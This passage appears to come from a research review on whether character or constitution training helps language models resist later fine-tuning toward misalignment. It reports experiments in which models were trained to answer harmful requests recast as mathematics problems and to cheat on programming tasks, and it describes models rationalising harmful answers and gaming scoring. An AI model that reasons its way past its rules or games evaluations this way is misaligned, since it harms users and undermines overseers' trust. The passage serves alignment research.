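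The evidence for that explanation is weak. With 1,200 answers per version, a gap as large as that between 7.0% and 6.0% would occur by chance about a third of the time. The 11 comparisons also share one baseline, so an unlucky run of the original model would have made every persona look protective. A constitution purely about recognising different kinds of message produced a rate of 7.9%, slightly worse than no character training. A version that combined this with ordinary good character had the best result, 3.8%, but both figures are based on about 240 answers.

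The results also depended on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, most personas were again protective, but the sarcastic one scored much worse than the original, averaging 65.9 compared with 85.0. The researchers tested no other models.

Critics on the forum where the results appeared said the most important control was missing. They wanted a version trained on neutral text for the same number of steps, because any extra fine-tuning might make a model harder to change afterwards. Others thought the training hardens whatever persona it produces, with no special skill involved. The secretly malicious persona fits this account, because it was also protective, at 6.0%. But it had scored 98.1 in a small test before the harmful training, so the scoring evidently couldn't detect its malice. The team accepted the point about controls and planned to try a neutral constitution, with traits such as reading a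 message before replying to it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how consistently models answer the same question in the same persona. Training on insecure code reduced this consistency by 75% on average, but training on secure code, the control, reduced it by 60%, which suggests that much of the loss was not specific to insecure code. After training on secure code, most of the inconsistent answers moved by a single point on the rating scale, while substantial changes were more common after training on insecure code.

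Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested resistance to harmful training after training a model on all their beneficial traits. They fine-tuned this model, and a version from before reinforcement learning, to give bad medical advice. Both got worse at medicine by similar amounts, but on a general test of misalignment the earlier version's score fell by 0.36 and the trained model's by only 0.08. The researchers acknowledge that the same objection applies here, because the earlier version had missed all of the reinforcement learning and not just the part about good traits.

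The test with prompts had a proper control and bears more directly on context. A prompt that asked for careless medical advice cut the control model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that asked for careful advice raised both scores by about 0.09. The trained model therefore responded less to the bad instruction but about as much to the good one. Those who defend sensitivity to context should want this selectivity, which is compatible with a strong general character.

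### Rewards for breaking the rules

One hard test of a trained character is further training that rewards the opposite behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, to follow a constitution with five rules. Three required avoiding harm, being honest and not gaming evaluations. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which the researchers added because they are easy to measure.

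The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering them in plain form. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the character-trained models still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule about harm learned just as slowly, so such a rule did not cause the delay. This supports the critics who suspect that any extra training makes a model somewhat slower to change.

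Character training held up better outside the behaviour that the rewards targeted. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating in programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat, but on short writing tasks with exploitable scoring they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Mixing in conversations that rewarded following the constitution did not reduce cheating in the programming tasks. These conversations included questions about not gaming a metric, so the models had practised the relevant value, but in a different format from the programming tasks.

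Earlier studies disagree about whether the effects of character training survive later training, and their disagreement fits these results. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which the effects of constitutional training and training against scheming mostly survived further reinforcement learning that did not reward the opposite behaviour. They also cite a study in which a small share of conflicting examples erased the effects of such training. How long a character lasts seems to depend heavily on whether the new training contradicts it.

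Before giving 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. The character-trained models had evidently considered the rule against harm, so the problem looks more like the rule being too weak than the rule not coming to mind. Reminders support this interpretation, because neither putting the constitution in the prompt nor beginning the model's reasoning with a mention of it brought harmful answers close to their earlier rate.

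Before the opposing training, the models almost always followed both arbitrary preferences, choosing the listed cheeses and the American companies. Afterwards, the preference for the cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for American companies often weakened, even in runs that did not reward breaking any rule. So two preferences that looked equally strong before this training differed in how well they resisted it.
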